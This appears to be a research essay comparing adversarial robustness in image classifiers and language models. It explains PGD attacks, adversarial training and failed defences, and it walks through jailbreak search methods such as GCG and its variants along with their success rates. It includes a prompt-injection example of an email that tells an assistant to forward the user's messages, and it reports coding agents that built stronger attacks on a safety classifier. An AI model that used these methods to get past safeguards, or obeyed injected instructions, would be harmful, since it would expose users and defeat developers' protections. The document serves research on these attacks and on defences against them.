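# Why adversarial robustness might differ between text generators and image classifiers

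## The two problems and the claim that one is easier

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has chosen to make a machine-learning model behave wrongly. In the classic case, the attacker changes a photograph's pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, and a model that had recognised a horse now classifies it as a truck. Researchers described such attacks on image-recognition networks in 2013, and nobody has yet found a defence that fully works, even on small test pictures. Language models have a related weakness, since certain wordings get a chatbot to write things that its developer trained it to refuse. A model's adversarial robustness is its ability to behave as intended when an attacker chooses the input.

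Researchers disagree about whether adversarial weaknesses are easier to repair in text generators than in image classifiers. An image classifier maps an image to one label from a fixed list, while a text generator is a language model that writes its output one small piece at a time. The two problems sound similar when described in words, but their formulas differ in several places, and most of the disagreement is about which of those differences matter.

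### Attacking an image classifier

An image reaches the classifier as a list of numbers. Each pixel has a brightness value between 0 and 255 (a colour pixel has three, for red, green and blue). The classifier turns the list into one score per label and reports the label with the highest score. During training, the developer adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, its parameters or weights, to lower a loss: a single number that grows as the scores favour wrong labels. An attacker wants the same number to go up. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the attacker's task as a maximisation, which for the most common kind of limit reads:

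$$\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y), \qquad S = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon\}$$

Here x is the original image, y is its correct label, and θ is the parameters, which the attacker cannot change. The perturbation δ is a list of amounts to add to the pixel values, L is the loss on the changed image, and S is the set of allowed perturbations. The double bars with the infinity sign mean the largest change to any single value, so a perturbation is in S if it changes no value by more than the limit ε. On CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small photographs in ten categories, researchers usually set ε to 8/255, or eight steps on the 0-to-255 scale. All the values can change at once, each by up to eight steps. An attack under such a limit is called a bounded attack. A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of test images it still labels correctly under that attack.

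The defender's task wraps around the attacker's:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The defender looks for the parameters θ that minimize the attacker's best result, averaged (the symbol E) over images and labels from the data distribution D. The practical way to do this is adversarial training, in which the developer trains the model on attacks generated against it during training.

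The limit ε is part of a threat model, the set of assumptions about an attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge under which a defence is supposed to hold. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) explain why image researchers restrict the attacker's capabilities. An unrestricted attacker could paint a truck over a horse, and "truck" would then be the right answer. A small limit is a proxy for requiring that the picture still show the same thing. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers have no reason to respect the limit, but defend it because it makes robustness well defined and because a model that fails within it will almost certainly fail against less restricted attackers too.

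The standard way to attack the maximisation is projected gradient descent (PGD). The gradient is a list of slopes, one per pixel value, which gives the direction in which a small change to that value would raise the loss. Each step of PGD follows this rule:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

The attacker computes the gradient ∇ₓL at the current image xᵗ, keeps only the sign (sgn) of each component, and moves each pixel value by the step size α in the direction of the corresponding sign. The projection Π then brings any value that is too far from the original back within the allowed distance.

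Take an image of two pixels with values 100 and 150, and a toy classifier that subtracts the first value from the second, takes off another 36, and answers "cat" if the result is positive and "dog" otherwise. The correct label is "cat". Raising the first pixel or lowering the second pushes the score towards "dog" and so raises the loss, which means that the gradient's signs are plus and minus. With a limit of 8 and a step size of 3, the attack runs as follows:

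| Step | After the gradient step | After the projection | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 100, 150 | 14 | cat |
| 1 | 103, 147 | 103, 147 | 8 | cat |
| 2 | 106, 144 | 106, 144 | 2 | cat |
| 3 | 109, 141 | 108, 142 | −2 | dog |

At the third step both pixels have moved by 9, which exceeds the limit of 8, so the projection returns them to 108 and 142. These values still flip the label. If the image had started with a score of 17, no bounded attack could have flipped the label, because moving two pixels by 8 each lowers this score by at most 16.

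In a real network the signs change as the attacker alters the image, so the attacker recomputes the gradient at every step. The attack usually starts from a random point inside the limit. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of test images and found that the final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, and the method became the standard test for image defences.

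PGD needs white-box access, meaning full access to the model's weights. An attacker with black-box access sees only the model's outputs. In the 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues tell evaluators to assume that the attacker also knows the defence and designs the attack around it, which is called an adaptive attack. They are concerned about gradient masking, where a defence makes the gradients useless for finding adversarial examples but doesn't remove the examples themselves. Plain PGD fails against such a defence, so the model looks robust.

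### Attacking a text generator

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token of the prompt into an embedding, a vector of real numbers, computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it and repeats. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, defined the attacker's goal as a prompt whose output trips a detector of toxic text. In more general notation, the attacker wants to

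$$\text{find } P \in V^{*} \text{ such that } \Pr_{R \sim G(P)}[R \in F] > \tau$$

V is the vocabulary and V* is the set of all token sequences of any length. P is the prompt and G is the generator. R is a response that G produces from P, usually with some randomness, which is why the formula includes a probability. F is the set of outputs the developer never wants to see, and τ is the probability of success that would satisfy the attacker. The experiments in the 2023 paper used no randomness and a crude F, consisting of every output that contained a word from a list.

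The formula has no ε, the limit on how much an attacker may change the input. *Mission Impossible* (2024), a statistical analysis of attacks on language models, points out that a reader can see any change to a prompt, so there is no imperceptible distance at which to set the limit. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give a deeper reason. The right label for an image depends on its content, so an attack is only interesting if it leaves that content unchanged. But a developer who forbids bomb-making instructions forbids them whatever the prompt, so an attacker may type anything.

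Membership of F is also harder to check than a label, because a person or another model has to read the response and decide. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) calls this person or model the judge and distinguishes it from the true criterion, for which it is often a poor substitute. The two problems also differ in which inputs an attacker can start from. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) notes that an attacker can turn any image into an adversarial example, whereas this kind of attack on a chatbot arises only when the prompt seeks objectionable content.

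The attacker also cannot apply projected gradient descent (PGD) directly to text. An attacker with access to the weights can calculate how a small change to a token's embedding would change the loss, but no token in the vocabulary has the changed embedding. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies this as the key difference from computer vision.

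Two kinds of attacker fit the formula. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and wants output that the developer forbids. In a prompt injection, the user is honest and the attacker is a third party who hides instructions in data that the model will process. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email with hidden instructions to forward the user's recent messages. An assistant asked to summarize the inbox reads these instructions and may follow them. A jailbreaker controls the whole user message and has no need for stealth, whereas an injector controls one document among many and may have to keep the attack inconspicuous. Success is often easier to verify for an injection, because one can check whether the messages were sent.

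### Two percentages on different scales

Researchers report robust accuracy for image classifiers. For text generators, they report attack success rate, which is the share of attempted goals that an attack achieves. Subtracting one of these percentages from 100 does not make it comparable to the other.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with a robust accuracy of 74% against attacks that change each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its range. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it first for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench, the public leaderboard. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, attacked Anthropic's Fable 5 with 7,826 harmful requests, using a second language model to rewrite each request in a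 branching search, and confirmed a jailbreak on 5.02% of them. Franco also charts "robustness" as 100% minus the attack success rate, which gives Fable 5 a score of 95%, compared with 74% for the top CIFAR-10 classifier.

The 21-point gap between the two figures is meaningless because they were measured under different limits and attacks. The 74% is the share of images the classifier still labeled correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that includes versions of PGD with full access to the weights. The attacks could change each image only within a tiny region around it. Without that limit, the figure would drop to zero, because the attacker could swap in a different picture. The 95% has no such limit, but it comes from a small search, a tree three levels deep and four prompts wide, by an attacker who saw only the model's replies. When a one-shot persuasive rewording replaced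 the search, the success rate on the same model and requests was 0.42%, which would put "robustness" over 99%.

Robustness scores for the two problems also have different denominators. A classifier must label every test image, while a language model can decline to answer, and one that declined everything would score 100%. Fable 5 replied to 56.1% of the tree-search attempts. Its headline attack success rate was 5.02%, compared with 8.52% for the earlier Opus 4.8, but on the prompts each model answered, Franco puts the rates much closer, at 9.7% and 10.1%.

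Success rates also depend on the number of tries, so even two rates for the same language model may not be comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison in which one attack scored 89% and GCG, a well-known method that swaps tokens one at a time, scored 31% against the same model. The first figure came from the best of 392 responses per request and the second from a single response. If a prompt succeeds with probability p on each try, the chance of at least one success in K independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ, so a 1% chance per try becomes 98% over 392 tries.

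Anthropic's figures for prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.6, as VentureBeat reports them, show the same dependence on budget. In an environment where the model operates a graphical interface, with no extra safeguards, the rate rose from 17.8% for one attempt to 78.6% by the two-hundredth. In a constrained coding environment it stayed at zero through 200 attempts. (Two hundred independent tries at 17.8% would succeed practically always, so the 78.6% also suggests that some targets were much harder than others.)

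Finally, scoring is imperfect for both problems. Franco counted a jailbreak only if at least four of five judge models agreed, and this panel confirmed 59.9% of the successes that the search's own scorer had flagged against Fable 5. Without the panel, the measured success rate would have been roughly 8%. For images, Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that about a tenth of the attacked pictures no longer fit their original labels even for people, so the practical maximum is around 90%, compared with the 74% reached.

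### Two changes at once

A fairer test would hold the attack and the scoring fixed and change one property of the model. The usual comparison, between an image classifier and a text generator, changes both the input, from pixels to tokens, and the output, from a label to text. Comparing an image classifier with a text classifier would change only the input, and comparing it with a model that generates text from images would change only the output.

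| | Output: one label from a fixed list | Output: text, token by token |
|---|---|---|
| **Input: tokens** | **Text classifier**, such as a spam filter. The attacker rewords a message until the label changes. | **Text generator**, such as a chatbot. The attacker looks for a prompt that leads to forbidden text. |
| **Input: pixels** | **Image classifier**. The attacker shifts pixel values until the label changes. | **Vision-language model**, a text generator that also accepts images. The attacker shifts pixel values until the model writes forbidden text. |

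The vision-language model is the most useful of the four for this purpose. In the common open designs, as Carlini and colleagues described them in 2023, one network encodes the image and another converts the result into the kind of embeddings the language model uses for tokens. The whole path is continuous, so an attacker with the weights can run PGD on the pixels as they would against a classifier.

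If having discrete input tokens is what protects a model, text classifiers should be more robust than image classifiers, and vision-language models should be about as fragile as image classifiers. If generating text is what protects it, vision-language models should withstand pixel attacks that defeat image classifiers, and text classifiers should have no advantage. The comparison is complicated because moving to the right-hand column usually changes the attacker's goal as well as the output format. Someone who shows a vision-language model a cat and wants it to write "dog" is attacking a text generator, but is trying to cause a wrong answer rather than forbidden text.

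### The claim and its opposite

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, make the optimistic claim for vision-language models. They trained such a model with circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts the internal states that would lead to harmful output. They then ran PGD on its input images for 1,000 steps with a limit of 32/255, four times the usual CIFAR-10 limit. They report that the model reliably withstood the attack "despite the ongoing challenge of achieving adversarial robustness in standalone image recognition". They say this is partly because a generator works in many steps and an attacker has to keep control through all of them. They also say that if someone uses the same model as an image classifier, the defence does nothing against a change of label, because no label is harmful in itself.

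Rando and colleagues argue that the move to language models has made the problems "harder to define, solve and evaluate". Harmful text has no formal definition, and there is no natural bound on the attacker. Without a bound, defenders have no basis for certified robustness, a proof that no input within a stated distance changes the outcome. Attacking is also harder, since gradients work poorly on tokens and people still find better jailbreaks by hand than automated search does. This weakens the optimists' case, because a defence that has beaten only weak attacks may have adversarial examples that nobody has found yet. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models are generally harder to attack than older ones, but they count this as progress in the average case and see hardly any in the worst case, which the image researchers' formula measures. Zou and colleagues' experiment is harder to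 dismiss on these grounds than most, since it used the image researchers' own attack on continuous pixels, though 1,000 steps of PGD towards one target sentence may not have been the strongest attack available.

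## How far image classifiers have been hardened

Without a defence, image classifiers have practically no adversarial robustness. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied an ordinary network that labels 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, but 0% under attack at the usual limit of 8/255. The best defended classifiers are about 74% accurate under the same limit, and nearly all of the improvement comes from adversarial training.

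### Training against an attacker

Adversarial training alternates between the two halves of the min-max formula. For each batch of training images, the developer first runs a short PGD attack on the current network, which is the inner maximisation. The outer minimisation is then an ordinary training step that adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked images. This step slightly changes the network's weak points, so the developer has to generate new attacks for the next batch.

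The result of adversarial training depends on the quality of the attack used during training. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) applied adversarial training to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and gained robustness to attacks of a single gradient step. Some of their networks became more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones, because the attack used the correct label to compute its step and the networks learned to exploit the traces this left. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) note that training on single-step attacks, which need little computation, doesn't carry over to more complex attacks, whereas training on PGD carries over better.

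Every PGD step needs a pass forward through the network and another back. Bartoldson and colleagues used ten steps, the common choice for CIFAR-10, and estimate that this makes training nine times as expensive. (An attack step is cheaper than a training step, because it needs slopes for the pixels but not for the weights.)

Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean images. Suppose that two cues separate cats from dogs. A faint texture raises some pixel values by 3 steps in cats and lowers them by 3 in dogs, and it is right for 95% of images. The outline of the ears involves differences of 60 steps but is right for only 85%. Ordinary training teaches the network to rely on the texture. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8 steps can reverse the texture but not the outline, so adversarial training shifts the network towards the outline, and clean accuracy falls from 95%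 to 85%. Real networks use thousands of cues, but the same applies to any that are informative and easy to reverse.

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared the accuracy of 186 robust models on clean images with that of undefended networks of the same or a similar design. On average, the robust models were less accurate by 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points on ImageNet. The ten most robust models on CIFAR-10 do better than that average, but they are still almost six points less accurate than the best undefended classifier, which reaches 99.5%.

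### Defences that did not last

Researchers have proposed many defences that need less computation, but a large share of them failed soon after publication. The usual cause was gradient masking, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) observed. According to *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020), defences masked gradients by including an operation with no usable gradient, adding randomness, or making gradients vanish or explode. Attackers overcame each form by replacing the operation with a smooth approximation when computing gradients (a technique called BPDA), averaging over the randomness, or searching without gradients.

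*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a single machine-learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, including one that converted pixels into coarse discrete codes. The researchers broke six of these completely and one partly. The remaining two defences used adversarial training. Carlini and Wagner had already defeated ten methods for detecting adversarial images in 2017. In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented thirteen more defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. Most of the inventors of those thirteen had tried adaptive attacks, but not thoroughly enough.

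Together, the three papers defeated thirty defences. The attackers chose their targets, so this count doesn't give a failure rate for the whole field. Adversarial training kept most of the robustness that its inventors reported, while defences that only obstructed the attacker's search lost most or all of theirs. Certified defences also survive, because no attack can overturn a correct proof, but the guarantee holds only within the distance that the proof covers.

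### A common test

After so many bad evaluations, researchers needed an attack that a defence's inventors couldn't accidentally weaken. AutoAttack, which appeared in 2020, has no settings to tune. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes its four parts. Two are variants of PGD with different loss functions. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label. The fourth, Square, tries random changes to square patches and keeps the ones that help the attack. Square doesn't use gradients, so gradient masking alone won't stop it. An image counts as correctly classified only if the classifier withstands all four attacks. In the *Beyond Accuracy* tests, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to below 10% for nearly every model without adversarial training.

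The RobustBench leaderboard applies this test to every model it lists. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced it, reports that AutoAttack found lower robustness than almost all of the original evaluations, so most published scores had been too high. To be listed, a classifier must have generally non-zero gradients, give the same answer each time it sees the same input, and run no optimisation loop while classifying. Classifiers that break these rules tend to hinder attacks without removing adversarial examples. Outsiders can submit stronger attacks, and the leaderboard then shows a "best known" score next to the AutoAttack score.

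Any such score is an upper bound, as Salvatore and colleagues point out, because someone may find a better attack. For plain adversarial training, the bound looks tight. On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred categories, RobustBench's top-ranked classifier scored 42.67% under AutoAttack. A newer attack from 2024 reduced this to 42.66%.

### The scores in late 2026

MeanSparse, which Amini and colleagues introduced, has the highest AutoAttack scores on both main test sets among the RobustBench entries that Bunzel surveyed. It scores 75.28% on CIFAR-10 and 62.12% on ImageNet, where the standard perturbation limit is 4/255. MeanSparse adds a filter before each activation function in a network that has already gone through adversarial training. When an internal value is close to its average, the filter outputs the average instead. This removes the small variations that an attacker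 exploits. Clean accuracy hardly changes, because values near the average carry little information about the label.

The filter wipes out the gradient there as well. Amini and colleagues acknowledge the masking, but argue that the improvement is real because the filter also helped against black-box attacks and their own adaptive attack removed only a little of the gain. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench records that other evaluators used PGD variants combined with BPDA to cut the method's score from 44.78% to 42.25%, slightly below the same network without the filter, so the whole advantage there had come from a weak test. The filter's gains of 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.6 points on ImageNet deserve the same suspicion, and the 73.71% of Bartoldson and colleagues' unfiltered network is the safer CIFAR-10 record.

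A model that isn't among the 30 in Bunzel's survey scores higher on ImageNet. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a network with about a billion parameters on about a billion images from the web. To save computation, they did most of the training on images only 84 pixels wide, with attacks of two or three steps, then finished with a short phase on full-size images. They report 71.0% robust accuracy and 83.9% clean accuracy.

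The undefended ImageNet figure in the table is for CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images to captions. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports this figure.

| Test set and limit | Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Undefended network (Salvatore and colleagues) | 94.8% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial training (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 93.7% | 73.7% |
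| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | The same with the MeanSparse filter | 93.6% | 75.3%, with masked gradients |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Undefended CLIP | 76.6% | 0% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Adversarial training, Swin-L network | 78.9% | 59.6% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | The same with the MeanSparse filter | 78.8% | 62.1%, with masked gradients |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Adversarial training at web scale (Wang and colleagues, 2024) | 83.9% | 71.0% |

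Small differences in this table mean little. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports 62.3% for the unfiltered Swin-L network on a different sample of 1,000 ImageNet pictures, which is as high as the filtered score.

### What scale can buy

Bartoldson and colleagues set out to learn whether more computing power would close the remaining gap. They trained eight sizes of one network design, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 images. They also varied the realism of these images by using seven different generator settings. When the images were perfectly realistic, their main formula for the loss under attack had the form

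$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and A, B, α, β and E are constants fitted to the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E is what remains however large they get, and less realistic images make it larger.

Bartoldson and colleagues used the formula to find that earlier record-holders were too large for the amount of data they had trained on. A network less than a third the size, trained with the same computing budget, scored a point higher. The formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, and that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips. These predictions extrapolate far beyond the data, since the team's best model used a little over 10²¹ operations. The predictions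 also assume that nobody finds a better training method or network design.

To measure human accuracy, three members of the team labelled the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their best network. They were about 25 percentage points less accurate on these than on the clean originals. Assuming they would also have correctly labelled every image the network got right, their average accuracy is 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The team judged 727 of the images invalid because the original label no longer fitted. In 39% of the invalid images, at least two of the three people chose the same wrong label as the network, because the attack had in effect changed the image to show a different animal or object.

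Removing the invalid images raises the network's score to 79.49% and the human score to 96.46%. The gap is 17 points with or without them, so the invalid images don't explain why the network does worse than people. The study was small, and its attacks were designed to fool the network, so the 90% human score doesn't measure how well people would withstand attacks designed for them.

Later work suggests that scale helps most when training includes attacks from the start. Wang, Xie and colleagues trained a CLIP model adversarially on web data instead of adjusting a finished one. Under attack at 4/255, it kept 60.0% accuracy on ImageNet without training on ImageNet's labels, compared with 42.5% for the best adjusted model. Its clean accuracy was 74.8%, within two points of undefended CLIP's. The loss was much larger on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that classifiers often get wrong,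 where clean accuracy was 46.1%, against 77.5% for undefended CLIP, although Wang and colleagues describe the loss in clean accuracy as little to none.

Scaling up without adversarial training helps much less. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models with visible distortions such as geometric masks, image corruptions and changes of artistic style. The attack success rate was about 3 points lower with ten times more training data, and about 13 points lower with a model ten times larger. At the rate for data, going from the smallest dataset in the study (1.2 million images) to the largest (22 billion) would lower attack success by only about 13 points. These distortions also aren't adapted to the model being attacked. When an attacker uses the model's gradients, undefended CLIP still scores zero, despite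 having been trained on 400 million images.

Robust classifiers also still differ from people in what they recognise. Reznik and colleagues used four robust classifiers to generate 1,008 images on which two classifiers confidently disagreed, then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each classifier matched people's choices about half the time, but the average had to be 50% because only one of the two classifiers could match each choice. A fairer test used 17 other robust models that were not used to make the images. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Salvatore and colleagues similarly found that even the most robust networks confidently recognise objects in a vast range of images that mean nothing to people, which they attribute to the geometry of high-dimensional inputs.

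### Slow progress at a high price

Image classifiers have become more robust to small perturbations, though Rando and colleagues call this a "toy" problem that remains "largely unsolved", which is fair if solving it means making classifiers as robust as people. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 network kept 45.8% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD. The record against AutoAttack, a stronger attack, reached 71% in 2023 and 74% in 2024. Bunzel, writing in July 2026, found no RobustBench entry newer than 2024, but this may be as much because researchers have turned to other problems as because this one is difficult.

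Each gain in robustness has taken substantial resources and is tied to a particular limit on the attacker's changes. Wang, Li and colleagues' ImageNet model has 71.0% accuracy when the attacker may change every pixel value by a small amount. Its accuracy is 46.7% when the limit is instead on the total size of the changes, which lets the attacker concentrate them on a few pixels.

Even 74% robust accuracy offers little security against an attacker who can choose the image. The best classifier gets roughly one CIFAR-10 image in four wrong, either unaltered or after adversarial changes of at most 8/255. An attacker who picks four images at random has about a 70% chance of getting at least one of these.

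## Searching over tokens instead of pixels

PGD works on images because an attacker can change a picture a little at a time. Text can't be changed this gradually, so attacks on text generators are slower and less reliable, but it is less clear that this makes the models safer. In 2018, a defence that made images discrete in a similar way seemed to beat every earlier defence, but other researchers broke it the same year.

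### The error in predicting a swap

Digital images are discrete too, since each pixel value is a whole number from 0 to 255, but these values are ordered and close together. An attacker can treat them as continuous, follow the gradient and round the result. Rounding moves each value by at most half a step, which is small when the attack may change it by up to eight. Tokens have no such order, and almost every point between the embeddings of "cat" and "dog" corresponds to no token. The attacker therefore has to jump from one token to another, and the gradient at the first token is a poor predictor of the loss at the second.

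An attacker of a text generator usually wants to lower a loss, which measures how unlikely the model is to write the desired text. Suppose that an embedding has two numbers, instead of the thousands in a real model, that the current token is at (0, 0), and that the loss is the squared distance from (1, 0). The loss then starts at 1, and its gradient at (0, 0) is (−2, 0), which predicts that a move to (a, b) changes the loss by −2a.

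| Move | Distance | Predicted change in loss | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small step to (0.1, 0), where there is no token | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.19 |
| Swap to token A at (0.8, 0.6) | 1 | −1.6 | −0.6 |
| Swap to token B at (3, 4) | 5 | −6 | +19 |
| Swap to token C at (−0.6, 0.8) | 1 | +1.2 | +2.2 |

The prediction is wrong by exactly the square of the distance, which is 0.01 for the small step and 25 for token B. The small step would be a valid change to a pixel, but an attacker changing a token can't take it. An attacker who trusts the gradient chooses B and raises the loss from 1 to 20, although A would have lowered it.

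Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Faster-GCG*, measured this error in real language models. They took the swaps that the gradient ranked highest and compared the predicted order with the true one. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the result was 0.044. (The comparison covers only the top-ranked swaps, so it doesn't show that the gradient is equally uninformative across the whole vocabulary.)

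Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, found the gradient slightly more informative on a different task, searching for prompts that activate a chosen internal feature of Google's small Gemma 2 2B model. The helpful token swaps were spread almost evenly across the gradient's ranking, but the top-ranked ones produced a disproportionate share of the total gain. An attacker therefore has to test candidate swaps, because the gradient only roughly predicts which ones will help.

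### Greedy coordinate gradient

Carlini and colleagues reported in 2023 that the text attacks of the time struggled against chatbots trained to refuse, and conjectured that a better search would succeed. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, confirmed this a month later with greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). The attack leaves the harmful request as it is and adds a suffix, typically of 20 tokens. It searches for the suffix that minimizes

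$$L = -\log p(\text{target} \mid \text{request}, \text{suffix})$$

where the target is the opening of an obliging reply, which agrees to help and repeats the request. A model that has started like this will usually go on to answer.

To get a gradient, GCG represents each token as a one-hot vector. This is a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the token in use and a 0 for all the others. Multiplying the list by the model's table of embeddings, W, picks out the embedding of that token. Looking up a row in a table has no gradient, but multiplication does, and a single backward pass through the model gives a slope for every entry:

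$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{i,t}} = g_i \cdot W_t$$

Here e with the subscripts i and t is the entry for token t at position i of the suffix, gᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position, and Wₜ is the embedding of token t. Subtracting the current token's slope from another token's slope gives the predicted change in loss from that swap. Each step of GCG then runs as follows:

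1. Compute the slopes for all tokens at all 20 positions.
2. Shortlist the 256 tokens with the most negative slopes at each position, which gives 5,120 possible swaps.
3. Pick 512 of these swaps at random, and run the model on each changed suffix to find its exact loss.
4. Keep the suffix with the lowest loss and return to the first step.

The method is greedy because each step takes the best swap it has tested, even if another swap would lead to a better suffix later. Llama 2, one of the models Zou and colleagues attacked, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a 20-token suffix allows 640,000 single swaps. Each step tests fewer than one in a thousand of them.

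A full 500-step GCG run takes 500 backward passes and 256,000 loss evaluations. A 20-step PGD attack on a classifier takes 20 forward and 20 backward passes, and even the 1,000-step attack on the circuit-breaker model took 1,000 of each. PGD also changes every pixel at each step, while GCG changes one token.

Defenders face this computational burden too. Adversarial training needs new attacks for every batch, which takes a lot of computation even with PGD. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), in *TROPT*, put one run of the original GCG at roughly 3 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations on models of 8 to 26 billion parameters. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their record CIFAR-10 classifier with a little over 10²¹ operations, enough for only three or four thousand such runs. Discrete input therefore also makes adversarial training, the one defence that has reliably worked for images, hard to use on text.

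Zou and colleagues compared GCG with three older methods at making a model write an exact harmful string. GCG succeeded on 88% of strings against Vicuna-7B, an open chatbot, and on 57% against Llama-2-7B-Chat. AutoPrompt, the closest earlier method, succeeded on 25% and 3% with the same number of evaluations. The main difference is that AutoPrompt picks one position at each step and tests swaps only there, while GCG tests swaps at all positions. PEZ and GBDA, which search in a continuous space and convert the result into tokens, produced none of the strings. AutoPrompt's 3% made Llama 2 look much more robust than it was, since a small change in the search raised the success rate to 57%.

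### Cheaper and better searches

Later work has found that GCG is quite wasteful. *TAO-Attack* (2026) criticises its ranking of swaps, which mixes up the direction of a swap with its length. In the example above, token B ranks first because it is five times as far away as token A, even though it is less well aligned with the downhill direction. Li and colleagues correct for this by adding a penalty proportional to the distance. With a penalty of 2 per unit of distance, the scores in the example become 0.4 for A, 3.2 for C and 4 for B, which puts the best swap first. In real models, the penalty raised the agreement between predicted and true rankings from 0.044 to 0.285.

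Li and colleagues also made the search favour higher-ranked swaps and skip suffixes it had already tested. Repeated tests had taken up about 6% of GCG's evaluations. These changes cut the budget from 256,000 evaluations to 32,000. With the smaller budget, the attack succeeded on an average of 78.1% of requests across five open models, and on 88.7% of requests to Qwen3.5-4B, one of the newest.

Since the gradient is so noisy, an attacker may not need to compute it exactly. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) trained a linear formula to predict the gradient from the model's internal state, which avoids the backward pass. GCG succeeded about as often with predicted gradients as with real ones (50.9% against 49.4% on Qwen2.5-3B, for example), and the predicted gradients produced at least twice as many successful attacks per second wherever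 the attack succeeded at all.

Ben-Tov and Sharif compared 14 search methods on four open models, giving each method the same amount of compute and ranking them by the lowest loss each reached. The best was PAL, a variant of GCG with slightly different sampling, which had an average rank of about 3, compared with about 4.5 for GCG. A version of PAL that uses random numbers in place of the gradient averaged about 5, close to GCG. The gap between the two versions of PAL shows that the gradient helps, but these attacks make most of their progress by testing candidates. Continuous methods such as PEZ and GBDA were again among the weakest.

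AI systems now design such searches. In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents more than 30 published attacks, a fixed computing budget and a script for scoring new algorithms, then let them work in a loop. One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that judges whether messages are safe. The best published method got 47.5% of 40 harmful queries past it, while the best algorithm designed by an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 got 80% past it.

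The second target was Meta-SecAlign-70B, which its developers had trained to resist prompt injection. The agent developed its algorithms on smaller, unrelated models by trying to force them to write random tokens. The best algorithm then succeeded in all 50 test cases against Meta-SecAlign-70B, while the best published method reached 82% after automated tuning. Success only meant getting the model to write one fixed word, which is much easier than extracting a long harmful answer.

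Most of the agents' progress came from recombining and tuning existing methods. The few new ideas were mainly ways to escape suffixes that no single token swap could improve. Opus 4.6 reached a best loss of 0.12 when it started with the full collection of methods, but only 2.12 when it started with just GCG and internet access. Recombination nearly doubled the success rate against one model, which suggests that the published searches were far from the best possible.

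### Attacking the embeddings directly

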